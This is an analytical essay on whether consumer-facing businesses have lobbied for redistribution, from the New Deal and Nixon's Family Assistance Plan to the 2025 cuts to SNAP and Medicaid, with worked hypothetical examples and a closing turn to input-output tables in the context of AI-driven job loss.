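Edward Filene, who co-owned a Boston department store, argued that mass production would fail unless workers earned enough to buy what it made. *The 'Labor Question'* (Fraser, 1989) places his store in a network of companies that met through the Taylor Society, which promoted the scientific management of factories. In the 1920s the Society also attracted Macy's, property developers in Philadelphia, and makers of clothing, appliances and building supplies, along with banks that financed such businesses, including Lehman Brothers, Goldman Sachs and Bank of America.

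Morris Cooke, the Society's president, told its members in 1928 that workers needed nationwide unions strong enough to bargain with any employer. He thought workers' demands had moved on from "the full dinner pail" to "the full garage".

In Fraser's account, this network gained influence after the Supreme Court struck down Roosevelt's industrial codes in 1935. Within about eighteen months, Congress had passed the Social Security Act, a tax on wealth, and the Wagner Act, which protected workers' right to bargain through unions. Fraser argues that the laws' architects meant to stimulate mass consumption. Frances Perkins, the labour secretary, had already said in 1933 that shorter hours and higher wages were "really essential economic factors for recovery". Alexander Sachs, an economist who had worked with Lehman Brothers, wanted the government to sponsor public works and credit for housing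 and durable goods.

In this account, older industries that supplied infrastructure and raw materials, and the bankers who financed them, resisted unions and redistribution. This division looks much like the one between consumer-facing and business-to-business firms.

There is much stronger evidence that officials were motivated by demand than that companies were. Fraser does not show that Macy's or the appliance makers lobbied for a union law, and membership in a society that promoted efficient management does not establish that they did. He also relies heavily on an unpublished manuscript by Peter Friedlander for the links between these businesses. Filene seems to have believed sincerely in high wages, but his partners had stopped him from running the store in 1928, so his opinions are a poor guide to the company's position. Fraser writes that the strategy had not yet won over most entrepreneurs.

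Companies that accepted unions later in the decade had reasons related to production. Fraser describes a bargain in which employers granted job security, grievance procedures and good pay in return for fewer disruptions. Some steel mills near bankruptcy cooperated with the union because it helped them raise productivity. Carle Conway, the chairman of Continental Can, said anybody who knew business would be naive to think managers had wanted collective bargaining, but he thought it could now benefit both sides.

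### Companies that could afford Roosevelt

The political scientist Thomas Ferguson offers a different explanation of Roosevelt's business support. In essays published in the 1980s, he argued that the Democrats' main business backers were large international companies that employed few people relative to their sales, such as oil companies, and the bankers who shared their interest in foreign trade. Higher wages and stronger unions cost these companies little, and they wanted the lower trade barriers that the Democrats offered.

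The bankers' interest came partly from the First World War, which had turned the United States from a debtor into a creditor. European borrowers could repay New York banks only by earning dollars, which was easier when American tariffs were low. Textile mill owners, by contrast, had large payrolls and feared imports, so they had two reasons to oppose Roosevelt.

Payrolls matter even if every company gains sales, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose three firms each sell $10 million of goods a year. A law raises all wages by 10%, and customers spend 7% more at each firm. Each firm keeps 30 cents of every extra dollar of sales as profit before paying its own higher wages.

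| Firm | Payroll | Extra profit from sales | Extra wages | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil refiner | $0.8 million | $210,000 | $80,000 | +$130,000 |
| Department store | $1.5 million | $210,000 | $150,000 | +$60,000 |
| Textile mill | $3 million | $210,000 | $300,000 | −$90,000 |

The three firms gain equally from their customers and differ only in their payrolls. Higher supplier prices could also erase the department store's gain. If it buys $6.5 million of goods from suppliers who raise their prices by 1% to cover their own higher wages, it pays $65,000 more and ends up slightly worse off, unless it charges its shoppers more.

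If customers spent nothing extra, the refiner would lose $80,000, less than 1% of its sales, and the mill would lose $300,000. The refiner could easily accept its loss in exchange for better access to foreign markets. Consumer demand plays no part in Ferguson's explanation.

### Who paid for the 1936 campaign?

The sociologist Michael Webber tested these ideas against records of party donations in the 1936 presidential election. He first criticised Ferguson's theory in *Business, the Democratic Party, and the New Deal* (1991) and extended the analysis in *New Deal Fat Cats* (2000). He concluded that region and religion explained business donations better than industry did. According to Webber, the coalition behind Roosevelt's re-election included Southern Democrats, unions, Catholics, Jews and small businesses.

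This is a problem for the mass-consumption theory as well as for Ferguson's, because Jewish families had founded or owned several of the best-known firms in Fraser's network, including Filene's, Macy's, Lehman Brothers and Goldman Sachs. As a hypothetical example, if 70% of Jewish executives and 20% of Protestant executives in every industry gave to the Democrats, a group of 60 Jewish and 40 Protestant retail executives would include 50 Democratic donors. A group of five Jewish and 95 Protestant executives in another industry would include about 22. Retail would look more than twice as Democratic even though selling to households had no effect on donations.

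Ferguson rejected the test, arguing that Webber had sampled some people who did not belong and left out others who did, notably many Texas oilmen. He also said that Webber had excluded large payments by Standard Oil of New Jersey and General Electric, and that the campaign records were less complete than Webber implied. When Ferguson added archival material, he again found that the Democrats' corporate donors were more international and less labour-intensive than the Republicans'.

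The disagreement is partly about what counts as a company's support. A company's own donation is better evidence of its business interests than a director's personal donation, which may reflect his religion or home state. But neither shows which policy the donor wanted. General Electric, for example, sold both household appliances and power equipment, so its donations could fit either Fraser's theory or Ferguson's.

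Companies may not have been decisive. Skocpol (1980) argues that government and party organisations shaped the New Deal independently of business. Fraser gives voters a leading role, since he thinks the decade's mass political mobilisation preceded and inspired the great strikes. The available evidence suggests that some officials and a few businesspeople sincerely believed the economy needed mass consumption, and that many others found this a useful public argument. There is little sign that consumer industries as a group campaigned for policies to support it.

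The history of the 1938 minimum wage suggests that employers' need for cheap labour outweighed their interest in keeping people buying. Fraser reports that farmers' lobbyists fought the law because they feared its effect on agricultural wages. After Congress added exemptions, only 325,000 workers stood to gain immediately.

### The Committee for Economic Development

After the Second World War, some business leaders accepted that the government should support demand, but they attached conditions. *Corporations and the American Welfare State* (2019) describes the idea that business is hostile to the welfare state as one of the most widely held views about American politics. The main exception historians discuss is the Committee for Economic Development, which executives founded in 1942 to plan for the return of peace. Paul Hoffman of the carmaker Studebaker led it, and another early leader,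 Marion Folsom of Eastman Kodak, had advised the government on Social Security.

Many people expected the Depression to return once military spending fell. In 1947 the committee proposed that the federal government set tax rates to produce a small surplus when nearly everybody had a job, and then leave the rates alone. In a recession, tax receipts would fall and unemployment benefits would rise, so the budget would go into deficit without any new decision by Congress.

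Suppose national income is $165 billion at high employment, taxes take 20% of it and the government spends $30 billion. The budget then has a surplus of $3 billion. If a recession cuts national income by a tenth, to $148.5 billion, tax receipts fall to $29.7 billion. If spending on unemployment benefits also rises by $1 billion, the government has a deficit of $1.3 billion. This $4.3 billion swing from surplus to deficit makes up for about a quarter of the lost income.

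Keeping people buying was a real motive here, and a carmaker had an obvious reason to share it. But the rule did not let officials start new programmes whenever sales were weak, and it did not raise benefits. The economist Michał Kalecki predicted in 1943 that business leaders would dislike government spending to maintain employment, particularly when it subsidised mass consumption.

Tax cuts were easier for businesses to support. In 1963 Henry Ford II, head of the Ford Motor Company, and Stuart Saunders, a railway executive, led a business committee that lobbied for a large tax cut to stimulate the economy. The 1964 law reduced income tax for most households, cut the top rate from 91% to 70% and lowered the tax on company profits. This is probably the best example of American companies campaigning to give households more money to spend. A carmaker and a railway could agree on it because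 it reduced both companies' taxes.

It was a poor model for redistribution, though, because a household that pays no income tax gains nothing directly from a lower rate. If AI left many people without earnings, a similar campaign could satisfy companies and their better-paid customers without directly helping the households that had lost the most.

### Nixon's Family Assistance Plan

A better test came in August 1969, when President Richard Nixon proposed a guaranteed minimum income for families with children. His Family Assistance Plan was a kind of negative income tax and would have replaced the main American welfare programme, which mostly supported single mothers. According to the Nixon Library (2023), the plan would also have covered two-parent families whose members worked but earned little. *The reinvention of the American Welfare State* (van Halm, 2019) reports that each adult would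 have received $500 a year and each child $300, so a couple with two children and no income would have received $1,600. This was below the poverty line but more than most families on welfare received.

The plan paid a family of four with no earnings $1,600 a year. A family's first $720 of yearly earnings did not reduce its payment, but each further dollar reduced it by 50 cents, so the payment to a family of four reached zero when the family earned $3,920.

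The plan would have brought consumer industries little extra money. It would have cost the federal government roughly $4 billion a year more than the existing system, when American consumers were spending about $600 billion a year. The supermarket chain in the earlier example, which earned $450 million from a $100 billion transfer, would have earned only $18 million from this one, before paying its share of the tax.

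For some employers, the effect on workers was much larger. A father of two who worked 1,500 hours a year in a laundry at $1.20 an hour would earn $1,800, and the plan would add $1,060. If he halved his hours, his earnings would fall by $900 but the family's income would fall by only $450. Under the plan, he would keep 60 cents of each extra hour's pay, so the laundry would have to offer $2.40 to make an extra hour worth $1.20 to him again. The guarantee would also make it easier for him to leave and look for a better job.

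A factory worker who earned $6,000 a year would not have qualified for any payment, so the plan would not have affected his employer in this way. A car company might even have gained a few customers.

### Which businesses took sides?

The main business organisations disagreed about income support. The Committee for Economic Development supported a federal minimum income, and the National Association of Manufacturers, which had fought much New Deal legislation, gave Nixon's plan qualified support. The US Chamber of Commerce opposed it. The manufacturers' association represented many large firms that paid well above the plan's limit, while the Chamber's members included many local businesses that relied on cheap labour. Some of those local businesses were shops that poor families used, which would have sold more if their customers had more money.

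Some executives supported a guaranteed income even though their companies did not sell mainly to households. Joseph Wilson, the head of Xerox, which sold and leased its copiers mainly to offices, had chaired a group of executives that recommended a negative income tax before Nixon became president. Riots in American cities had made poverty an urgent issue for many executives, and a simpler welfare system appealed to those who thought the existing one wasteful.

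The Chamber explained its position in testimony printed in the Senate Finance Committee's *Social Security Amendments of 1971* (1972). By then the plan was part of a larger Social Security bill. Karl Schlotterbeck, a consultant who spoke for the Chamber, urged the senators to reject the supplement for the working poor because, according to research the Chamber had commissioned, it would lead recipients to work less. He also cited a Rand Corporation study and early results from an experiment in New Jersey.

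His argument was not entirely consistent. He had just dismissed the claim that generous welfare payments made men quit their jobs, and said that unemployed fathers on welfare did not stay on it to avoid work. A supplement might reduce the hours of people who had jobs without keeping unemployed men at home, but he did not explain why the effects would differ. The Chamber seems to have held evidence for the plan to a stricter standard than evidence against it.

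Neither of the Chamber's witnesses mentioned what poor families would buy, though both discussed automation. Schlotterbeck said that changes in agriculture had halved farm employment in twenty years, to fewer than 3.5 million workers, and had driven much of the migration to the cities. His colleague Seymour Wolfbein, the dean of a business school, expected machines to take over almost the last labour-intensive farm work. But he asked for free childcare, training, incentives for employers to hire welfare recipients, and public jobs for people who could not find other work. He also wanted to end the rule that took away two-thirds of a welfare recipient's extra earnings.

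These proposals would have cost public money and helped poor families, so the Chamber did not oppose all redistribution. It wanted benefits that brought people into work, which would have given its members more people to hire.

Consumer industries were almost absent from the hearings. The committee's list of public witnesses who testified in person includes chambers of commerce, life insurers, hospitals, a construction company and a council of Southern industrialists, but no national association of grocers, department stores or carmakers. The closest was a local council from Benton Harbor, Michigan, whose delegation included an official of the appliance maker Whirlpool. The National Federation of Independent Business, which represented many small shops, also testified. Retailers may have written to senators or met them privately, but they did not treat the bill as a major opportunity to gain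 customers.

The National Association of Manufacturers and the Committee for Economic Development are also missing from that list. They may have sincerely supported a minimum income, but by 1972 the Chamber was working harder to stop the bill than they were to pass it.

### Why the plan failed

The House passed both versions of the plan after its tax-writing committee approved them, according to Basic Income Today's *Fifty Years Later, Reflecting on the Defeat of Nixon’s Family Assistance Plan*. The Senate Finance Committee blocked the plan twice, and Michelmore adds that the Nixon administration eventually disowned it.

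In late 1970 the Senate Finance Committee voted 10 to 6 against the guaranteed income plan. The committee's *Social Security Amendments of 1970* (1970) shows that the bill it sent to the full Senate left out the plan but included trade measures, which a separate vote had kept in. These included import quotas that textile manufacturers wanted. The bill could therefore protect an industry with many low-wage workers from foreign competitors without guaranteeing such workers an income.

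Some opponents wanted more redistribution. Welfare recipients' organisations thought $1,600 was far too little, and some liberal senators agreed. Conservatives thought the plan cost too much and would discourage work. Russell Long of Louisiana, the committee's chairman, told the Chamber's witnesses that nobody with common sense would expect a man to work if he got as much for not working. But under the original plan, a family that earned more always had more money, at least before other benefits and taxes.

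Scholars disagree about how much weight to give cost. According to Van Halm, some historians emphasise the lack of a political majority, while other scholars, including the sociologists Jill Quadagno and Brian Steensland, emphasise ideas about race, gender and which poor people deserve help. Many white Americans associated welfare with Black single mothers. The plan put these mothers and low-paid workers in one programme, which blurred the line between the two groups.

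Low-wage employers' interests are hard to separate from race, especially in the South, where Black workers did much of the worst-paid work. Phil Landrum, a Georgia congressman, complained that the plan would leave nobody to push wheelbarrows and press shirts. He was speaking for employers of labourers and laundry workers, but he was also defending a social order in which Black Southerners had few alternatives to those jobs. The South had the most poor families and would have received a large share of the money, so Southern politicians should have supported the plan if they cared mainly about local shops' sales.

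The measures Congress accepted instead fit this explanation. In 1972 it created a national minimum income for poor people who were old, blind or disabled, whom few employers wanted to hire. In 1975, with Long's support, it introduced a tax credit for low-income parents that paid nothing to people without earnings. Both measures gave poor households more money to spend without making it easier for healthy adults to refuse badly paid jobs.

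### If employers no longer needed the workers

Mechanisation has reduced this kind of opposition before. The economists Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie argue that Southern cotton planters resisted federal welfare programmes because they wanted their workers to depend on them for housing, credit and help in old age. Once machines picked the cotton, in the 1950s and 1960s, planters had less need to keep workers on the land, and Southern politicians had less reason to block the expansion of welfare. By the time of Nixon's plan, most of the employers who stood to lose from it were in other trades, such as laundry, construction and domestic service.

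AI could have a similar effect on offices and shops. A retailer that had automated its checkouts and warehouses would have no cashiers who might quit if they received a basic income. It would no longer face the conflict between its interests as a seller and as an employer that many members of the Chamber faced in 1972.

Restaurants, care homes and hotels would change sides later if they still needed many low-paid workers. They also sell to households, so consumer industries could be divided over a basic income while some had automated and others had not.

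## Which industries lobby today for benefits that their customers spend with them?

Consumer industries take much more interest in benefits that must be spent on particular goods or services than in cash that people can spend anywhere. Grocers lobby on food stamps, hospitals and insurers on health coverage, landlords on rent support, and internet companies on broadband discounts. Consumer industries took little part in the fight over Nixon's income plan, which offered unrestricted cash.

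Capture share explains much of this. Food stamps, officially the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), arrive on a payment card that works only for food. The economists Justine Hastings and Jesse Shapiro followed the customers of a large grocery chain from 2006 to 2012 and found that they spent 50 to 60 cents of each extra SNAP dollar on additional food, but no more than about 10 cents of each extra dollar of cash. At those rates, a grocer should care at least five times as much about food stamps as about the same amount of cash.

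The gap surprises economists because most SNAP households could use the benefit for groceries and spend the money it frees on other things. *Short-Run Impacts of SNAP Restriction Waivers on Beverage Purchases* (Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 80% of SNAP households spend more on eligible food than they receive in benefits. An older study of the programme's introduction did find that food stamps raised food spending about as much as cash would.

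Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas found new evidence that people treat SNAP benefits and cash differently. In early 2026 ten states stopped residents from buying soft drinks with SNAP. Recipients could still buy soda with their own money, but the average SNAP household bought 13% less of it, or 24 ounces a month. Households that spent the most on food beyond their benefits could most easily have switched to paying with their own money, yet they cut their purchases by 40 ounces. Recipients probably set the card aside as food money and take its rules as a guide to what they should buy with it. The study covers only the first months of the restrictions, and many of the receipts did not show the size of the drink.

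| Earmarked programme | Who received it | Cost | Sellers | What they asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP | 42.1 million people a month in 2025 | $102 billion a year | Grocers, food and drink makers | Smaller cuts, no limits on what people may buy | Congress cut it by about 20% over ten years, and 18 states have limits in force or pending |
| Medicaid (health cover for people on low incomes) | About 70 million people in 2025 | Over $900 billion a year | Hospitals, insurers | Wider eligibility, then protection from cuts | Forty states widened it, and Congress made large cuts in 2025 |
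| Enhanced health insurance subsidies | About 22 million people in 2025 | About $35 billion a year | Insurers, hospitals | An extension beyond 2025 | Congress let them lapse |
| Emergency rent support, 2020–2021 laws | More than 10 million payments | $46.5 billion in total | Landlords | The money, and an end to the ban on evictions | They got both |
| Affordable Connectivity Program (internet discounts) | 23 million households in early 2024 | About $8 billion a year | Internet providers | $7 billion to keep it going | It ended in June 2024 |

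### Grocers and the cuts of 2025

SNAP is the best test because the stores where recipients spend their benefits are easy to identify. The program cost $101.7 billion in the 2025 fiscal year (USDA Economic Research Service), of which $95 billion went to households as benefits (USDA Food and Nutrition Service, *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*, 2026). Supermarkets and superstores took in over 79% of benefits in 2021 (USDA Food and Nutrition Service, *2021 SNAP Retailer Management Year End Summary*).

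The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 budget law, extended large tax cuts and reduced SNAP by an estimated $187 billion over ten years. When the House passed its version in May, the National Grocers Association, which represents independent supermarkets, applauded it. In the association's *Statement by NGA President & CEO Greg Ferrara* (2025), Ferrara praised the tax breaks for small businesses but called the SNAP changes "deeply concerning". The Wisconsin Grocers Association took the same position in *Grateful for tax reform, concerned about FoodShare cuts* (2025).

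In June the National Grocers Association welcomed a milder Senate version. It had "strongly advocated" this approach, which it said avoided $80 billion in SNAP changes, and it looked ahead to supporting the whole bill (*Statement on the Senate's SNAP Funding Proposal*, 2025).

The House bill would have made every state pay at least 5% of its SNAP benefits from 2028. The final law was milder, and states that make few payment errors pay nothing toward benefits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) and Related Nutrition Programs in P.L. 119-21* (2025). Other groups, obviously including state governments, also had reasons to want the milder version.

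A grocer might accept the cuts because the law's tax breaks could offset the lost profit. As a rough example, suppose an independent shop sells $20 million of goods a year and makes a 2% profit, or $400,000. The law kept a deduction that lets the owner exclude 20% of that profit from tax, which saves $24,000 a year at a 30% tax rate. If the shop takes 5% of its sales through SNAP and the programme shrinks by a fifth, its customers lose $200,000 in benefits. They replace some of this with their own money, so sales fall by about $110,000. At a 25% margin on extra sales, the shop loses $27,500, which is $3,500 more than the deduction saves. The law's other tax breaks, such as faster write-offs for equipment, could cover the difference.

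A shop in a poor district that took 20% of its sales through SNAP would lose $110,000 and gain the same $24,000, so its owner should have opposed the bill. The association represents both kinds of shop.

In Ms. Magazine's *Walmart, Kroger and Big Food Love SNAP Dollars* (2025), the public policy professor Christopher Bosso complained that food industry associations had expressed concern but that Walmart, Kroger, Tyson and Kraft Heinz had not made "a peep". He suggested that the companies valued their tax breaks or wanted to stay on good terms with President Trump.

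They may also have had little at stake. Walmart takes 24% of all spending by SNAP shoppers, three times Kroger's share, according to Axios' *How the SNAP freeze will squeeze Walmart and grocery stores* (2025). That figure includes what these shoppers spend from their own money, though Bosso treats it as Walmart's share of SNAP dollars. SNAP spending fell by nearly $11 billion in the 2026 fiscal year, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Must Delay SNAP Cost Shift to Stanch SNAP Participation Losses* (2026). If food sales fell by 55 cents for each SNAP dollar lost and Walmart bore 24% of the loss, it lost about $1.5 billion in sales, roughly 0.3% of what it sells in the United States.

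Some food makers depend more on SNAP. The Shelby Report (2025), a grocery trade publication, found that shoppers used SNAP on 10.6% of trips that included Post cereals and 8.4% of trips that included Tyson products.

A company that is silent in public may still lobby in private or through an association, and disclosure forms rarely show which side it took. FMI, which represents food retailers and their suppliers, listed the budget law under food, pharmacy and tax in its *Lobbying Report* (2025), signed that October. FMI may have wanted the tax provisions and opposed the food ones, but the form has no place to state a position.

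Grocers have since asked for better terms on SNAP sales as well as for more money. In April 2026 the House passed a farm bill that kept the $187 billion of SNAP cuts, according to Retail Brew's *How a new farm bill's SNAP cuts could affect retailers* (2026). The National Grocers Association supported the bill. It also praised the Senate's text, which would permanently ban fees on SNAP card payments and make online SNAP shopping permanent. A ban on fees protects grocers' profit on each SNAP dollar, even if customers have fewer of those dollars to spend.

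One of the cuts would matter a great deal if AI displaced many workers. Adults without young children can receive SNAP for only three months in any three years unless they work or train for about 20 hours a week. The law extended this limit to people aged 55 to 64 and to parents whose youngest child is 14 or older. It also stopped most areas from suspending the limit unless local unemployment exceeds 10%. A 58-year-old clerk who lost her job to AI could lose her SNAP benefits after three months, and her grocer could lose sales as a result. The grocers didn't mention this possibility in their 2025 statements.

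### Drink makers and the soda bans

Drink makers lobbied openly on SNAP in 2025, but mainly on what people could buy with it. The American Beverage Association spent $790,000 lobbying on SNAP and other issues in the first three months of that year, its highest quarterly total since 2010, according to Undark's *A Possible SNAP Soda Ban Gains Momentum from MAHA* (2025). PepsiCo reported lobbying on "purchasing restrictions" and Coca-Cola on SNAP generally.

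The beverage industry also campaigned in the states. In July 2025 Pepsi and Coca-Cola bottlers presented the Kentucky Beverage Association's *SNAP + Beverages* (2025) to Kentucky legislators, beginning with the industry's jobs, wages and taxes. An industry representative told Undark that the dispute was about "singling out our products", not money.

But a soda ban would cost drink makers about as much as the fall in SNAP spending did. If all 22.4 million SNAP households bought 24 fewer ounces of soda a month, sales would fall by about 540 million cans a year, or about $320 million at 60 cents a can. The $11 billion drop in SNAP spending would have cut food sales by about $6 billion. Households spend around 5% of their food budgets on soft drinks, so the drop cost drink makers about $300 million. A soda ban puts the whole loss on one industry, whereas a general cut spreads it across everyone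 who sells food, which gives each industry a reason to let the others do the lobbying.

Grocers joined the drink makers. In 2026, they and several convenience store and fuel retailer groups asked Congress not to set national limits before the state trials finished, according to the National Grocers Association's *NGA Urges Congress to Reject New SNAP Restrictions in Farm Bill*.

Neither industry stopped the states from imposing limits. Higham (2026) reports in *USDA hit with new lawsuit over SNAP benefit junk restrictions* that limits were in force or pending in 18 states by November 2026. The most important defeat for the limits came in June, when a judge struck them down in five other states after SNAP recipients sued. Sanders (2026) reports in *SNAP Food Waiver Facing Legal Challenge In 5 States* that the government has since approved a new version for Nebraska, one of the five, and that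 the recipients' lawyers have asked a court to block it.

### Hospitals and Medicaid

Hospitals have lobbied for redistribution more consistently than grocers. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 extended Medicaid to more low-income adults, but in 2012 the Supreme Court let each state decide whether to take part. Hertel-Fernandez, Skocpol and Lynch (2016), in *Business Associations, Conservative Networks, and the Ongoing Republican War over Medicaid Expansion*, found that hospitals pushed for expansion almost everywhere. They wanted more insured patients, and the law was going to reduce the federal payments that helped them treat uninsured people.

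Hospitals took the same side in nearly every state, so their position cannot explain why some states expanded Medicaid and others refused. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues looked at state chambers of commerce, which represent businesses of all kinds. They scored each chamber from 0, for no public support, to 3, for endorsing expansion, employing a health policy specialist and having a health company on its board. They also scored the strength of conservative campaign groups, which opposed expansion in every state.

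Their statistical model covered the decisions of 43 states between 2013 and 2015.

| Change | Effect on the chance of expansion |
|---|---|
| Chamber of commerce support from 0 to 3 | +37 percentage points |
| Full Republican to full Democratic control | +52 points |
| Weakest to strongest conservative groups | −70 points |

Forty-three cases is a small sample for a model with five explanatory factors. Chambers may also have endorsed Medicaid expansion where they already expected it to pass, which would make them look more influential than they were. Four case studies give some reassurance. In Michigan, Indiana, Missouri and Virginia, both the governor and the state chamber supported expansion. Michigan and Indiana expanded Medicaid, while conservative groups blocked expansion in Missouri and Virginia, which both adopted it a few years later.

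Shops, builders and manufacturers do not usually campaign for a benefit for poor people. They could do so cheaply in this case because the federal government covered the whole cost of the new patients until 2016 and was due to cover 90% from 2020. A Missouri company paid the same federal taxes whether or not its state took the money. The Missouri chamber's health lobbyist told the researchers that he was "not huge on Keynesian economics", but that $2.2 billion would not otherwise reach the state's economy.

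The US Chamber of Commerce and the National Federation of Independent Business, which faced the national bill, criticised the health law, according to a summary of Hertel-Fernandez's research for the Scholars Strategy Network. But the Montana Budget & Policy Center's *Chambers of Commerce on Medicaid Expansion* (2013) reports that at least 25 state and local chambers had backed Medicaid expansion by February 2013.

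Hospitals also fought the 2025 budget law, which cut federal Medicaid spending by more than $900 billion over ten years. Unlike the independent grocers, the American Hospital Association opposed the bill outright. Most American hospitals are non-profit or public, so lower taxes on profits could not make up for lost patients. The bill passed, but the Senate had added a $50 billion fund for rural health care. Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas mention that the government later gave extra money from that fund to states that applied for soda bans. The concession to hospitals therefore helped pay for a policy that another industry was fighting.

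Insurers and hospitals lost again at the end of 2025, when Congress let the enhanced subsidies for private health insurance expire. The government paid these subsidies directly to insurers, so insurers had a clear interest in keeping them. They had run a joint advertising and lobbying campaign with hospitals and patient groups to get the subsidies extended.

### Landlords and internet providers

Landlords had the clearest success. The National Multifamily Housing Council, which represents large apartment owners, joined tenants' organisations in asking Congress for rent support. Congress provided $25 billion in December 2020 and about $21.5 billion more in March 2021. Local agencies usually paid the landlord directly, often for months of unpaid rent that an unemployed tenant could not have repaid.

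The two sides disagreed about evictions. The federal government had banned most evictions for unpaid rent, and landlords' groups sued to end the ban. They won in the Supreme Court in August 2021, when much of the rent money had not yet reached anyone. Landlords wanted tenants to have money for rent, but they also wanted to be able to evict those who did not pay.

In the summer of 2020 the housing council also lobbied for cash, urging Congress to extend the extra unemployment benefit, then $600 a week. Tenants without wages spend much of any cheque on rent, so landlords received a large share of the money even though it carried no conditions. Apartment owners also employ few people for each dollar of rent, so they had little reason to worry that the benefit would make hiring harder.

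Internet providers were less successful. From the end of 2021, the Affordable Connectivity Program took $30 a month off low-income households' internet bills, and the government reimbursed the providers. When the money began to run out, Charter, Comcast, AT&T and Verizon all supported a bill that would have added $7 billion, but Congress never voted on it.

AT&T's chief executive, John Stankey, wanted large online companies such as Google to help pay for broadband discounts, because they profit when more people are online. AT&T has an interest in such a subsidy because it sells internet service.

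Providers may have had less to lose than the programme's size would suggest. Charter had about five million customers in the programme, the most of any company, and lost 149,000 internet customers in the quarter when the programme ended. More left later, but most stayed and paid full price or moved to a cheaper plan. Much of the subsidy had therefore paid for connections that people would have kept anyway, so it added much less to providers' sales than the $8 billion a year it cost.

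### Who lobbied over cash?

Congress paid households an unusual amount of cash during the pandemic, so the same industries had a chance to campaign for it.

| Cash programme | Who received it | Cost | Position of business groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus cheques, 2020–2021 | Most households, in about 476 million payments | $814 billion | The US Chamber backed the first round as part of a wider rescue and wanted a narrower third round | Congress approved three rounds |
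| Expanded child tax credit, 2021 | Families of about 61 million children | About $93 billion in six monthly payments | The US Chamber and the National Association of Manufacturers opposed the bill that would have extended it, mainly over its taxes on companies | It lapsed after December 2021 |
| Extra unemployment benefit of $300 a week, 2021 | About 16 million claimants in May | About $5 billion a week | The US Chamber and low-wage employers wanted it ended | About half the states stopped it early, and it lapsed in September |
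| Smaller child credit, 2024 | About 16 million children | About $33 billion over three years | The same two associations backed the bill, which also cut business taxes | The House passed it and the Senate blocked it |

The government borrowed the money for the pandemic stimulus cheques, so no firm faced an immediate tax bill, and almost every retailer should have supported them. Walmart credited the payments with lifting its sales, but there is little public sign that retailers led a campaign for them. Congress needed little persuading and approved the first round within weeks, so the lack of a visible campaign is weak evidence that retailers wouldn't lobby for such payments.

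In March 2020 the National Restaurant Association requested $325 billion in grants, loans and other relief, and Congress later created a $28.6 billion fund for restaurants alone. A restaurant receives all of a grant made to it, but only a few cents of each dollar sent to a household. If AI cut deeply into household spending, consumer firms might also ask for subsidies for themselves before asking for money for their customers.

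Employers objected most strongly to unemployment benefits. In May 2021, after a month of weak hiring, the US Chamber called for an end to the extra $300 a week and estimated that a quarter of recipients were better off than when they were working. Restaurants and other low-wage employers had made the same complaint for months.

They were asking for their own customers to have less money. Kyle Coombs, Arindrajit Dube and colleagues compared the bank records of unemployed workers in states that stopped the benefits early with those in other states. On average, the first group lost $278 a week in benefits, earned $14 a week more and spent $145 a week less. The study covered a few weeks of an unusual summer, but lost sales on that scale would have affected most consumer businesses.

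Restaurants could still gain from ending the benefit. Suppose 16 million claimants each spent $145 a week more because of the benefit, restaurants received 6% of that, and 30% of the extra sales became profit. The industry would earn about $42 million a week in extra profit. It employed around 11 million people. If each worked 25 hours a week, a raise of only 15 cents an hour would cancel the gain. Restaurants complained of much larger raises, although the benefit was only one possible cause. A landlord with the same customers and few staff could take the opposite view, as the housing council did.

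The 2024 tax bill showed how business groups could come to support cash for poor families. It combined a larger child credit for low earners with tax breaks for research, equipment and interest costs, and paid for both mostly by ending a pandemic subsidy for employers early. In 2021, the same associations had fought a child credit that came with higher company taxes. In 2025, independent grocers accepted cuts to SNAP in a bill that lowered their taxes. In each case, the association's position followed the tax provisions more closely than the benefit.

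### A retailer who wanted a basic income

Götz Werner (1944–2022), who founded the German chemist chain dm, is the best-known retailer who campaigned for unrestricted cash payments. From about 2005 he argued in books, lectures and interviews that every resident should receive an unconditional basic income, often suggesting around €1,000 a month. He said machines were producing more goods with fewer workers, so income should no longer depend on having a job.

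Werner wanted to pay for it with a tax on consumption, which would gradually replace taxes on wages and profits. Shoppers would pay this tax at his own tills, but he argued that they would pay about the same in total as before. Companies already pass on payroll contributions and other taxes in their prices, he said, so prices before tax would fall if those taxes disappeared.

Suppose the tax made up half of every shelf price and the basic income was €1,000 a month. A person who spent €1,500 a month would pay €750 in tax and come out €250 ahead. A person who spent €6,000 would pay €3,000 and come out €2,000 behind. The break-even point would be €2,000 of spending a month. These sums leave out the effect of abolishing other taxes, as Werner wanted, which would help high earners most. People who saved much of their income would pay little tax until they spent it.

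The plan suited a chain like dm because a chemist chain has a large payroll and gains when a government taxes sales instead of wages. Most of its customers spend modest sums and would gain overall. The tax would also keep raising money if machines replaced workers, because it falls on goods and not on the people who make them. But if people spent the whole €1,000 of basic income, the tax would bring back only €500, and the other €500 would have to come from tax on spending out of wages or profits. If wages disappeared and the owners of the machines saved their profits, the tax would not raise enough to fund the basic income.

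Werner's commercial interest probably did not drive his campaign. He spoke mostly about freedom and dignity. He thought people who could afford to refuse a job would do better work, the opposite of what the US Chamber feared in 2021. He campaigned mainly in his own name, other large German retailers did not join him, and no German government adopted the plan.

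## How far do firms that sell to other businesses depend on ordinary consumers?

Grocers and landlords lobby for benefits that their customers receive. A cloud company has no household customers, but it can lose sales when households lose wages. Suppose it sells 60% of its computing power to retailers and 40% to AI developers. If the retailers lose shoppers and cut their purchases by a fifth, the cloud company loses 12% of its sales.

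The cloud company can also lose sales through the AI developers. Suppose the developers use a quarter of their computing power to run chatbots for the same retailers, and the rest to train new models. If the retailers also buy a fifth less chatbot service, the developers need less computing power, and the cloud company loses another 2% of its sales. In total, 70% of its sales depend on shoppers, and the other 30% depend on investors who pay for new models because they expect to profit later.

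### Tracing sales to the final buyer

Economists use input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to trace sales across a whole economy to their final buyers. These are households, governments, foreign customers, and firms that invest in lasting things such as buildings, machines and software. Everything else is an input to something that one of these buyers pays for, so a miller who sells only to bakers still depends on the families who buy the bread.

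The calculation starts with what one kind of buyer purchases, adds the inputs that went into those purchases, then the inputs that went into those inputs, and so on. If f lists households' purchases from each industry, and A shows how many cents of each input go into a dollar of each product, the output that households support is

x = f + Af + A²f + A³f + …

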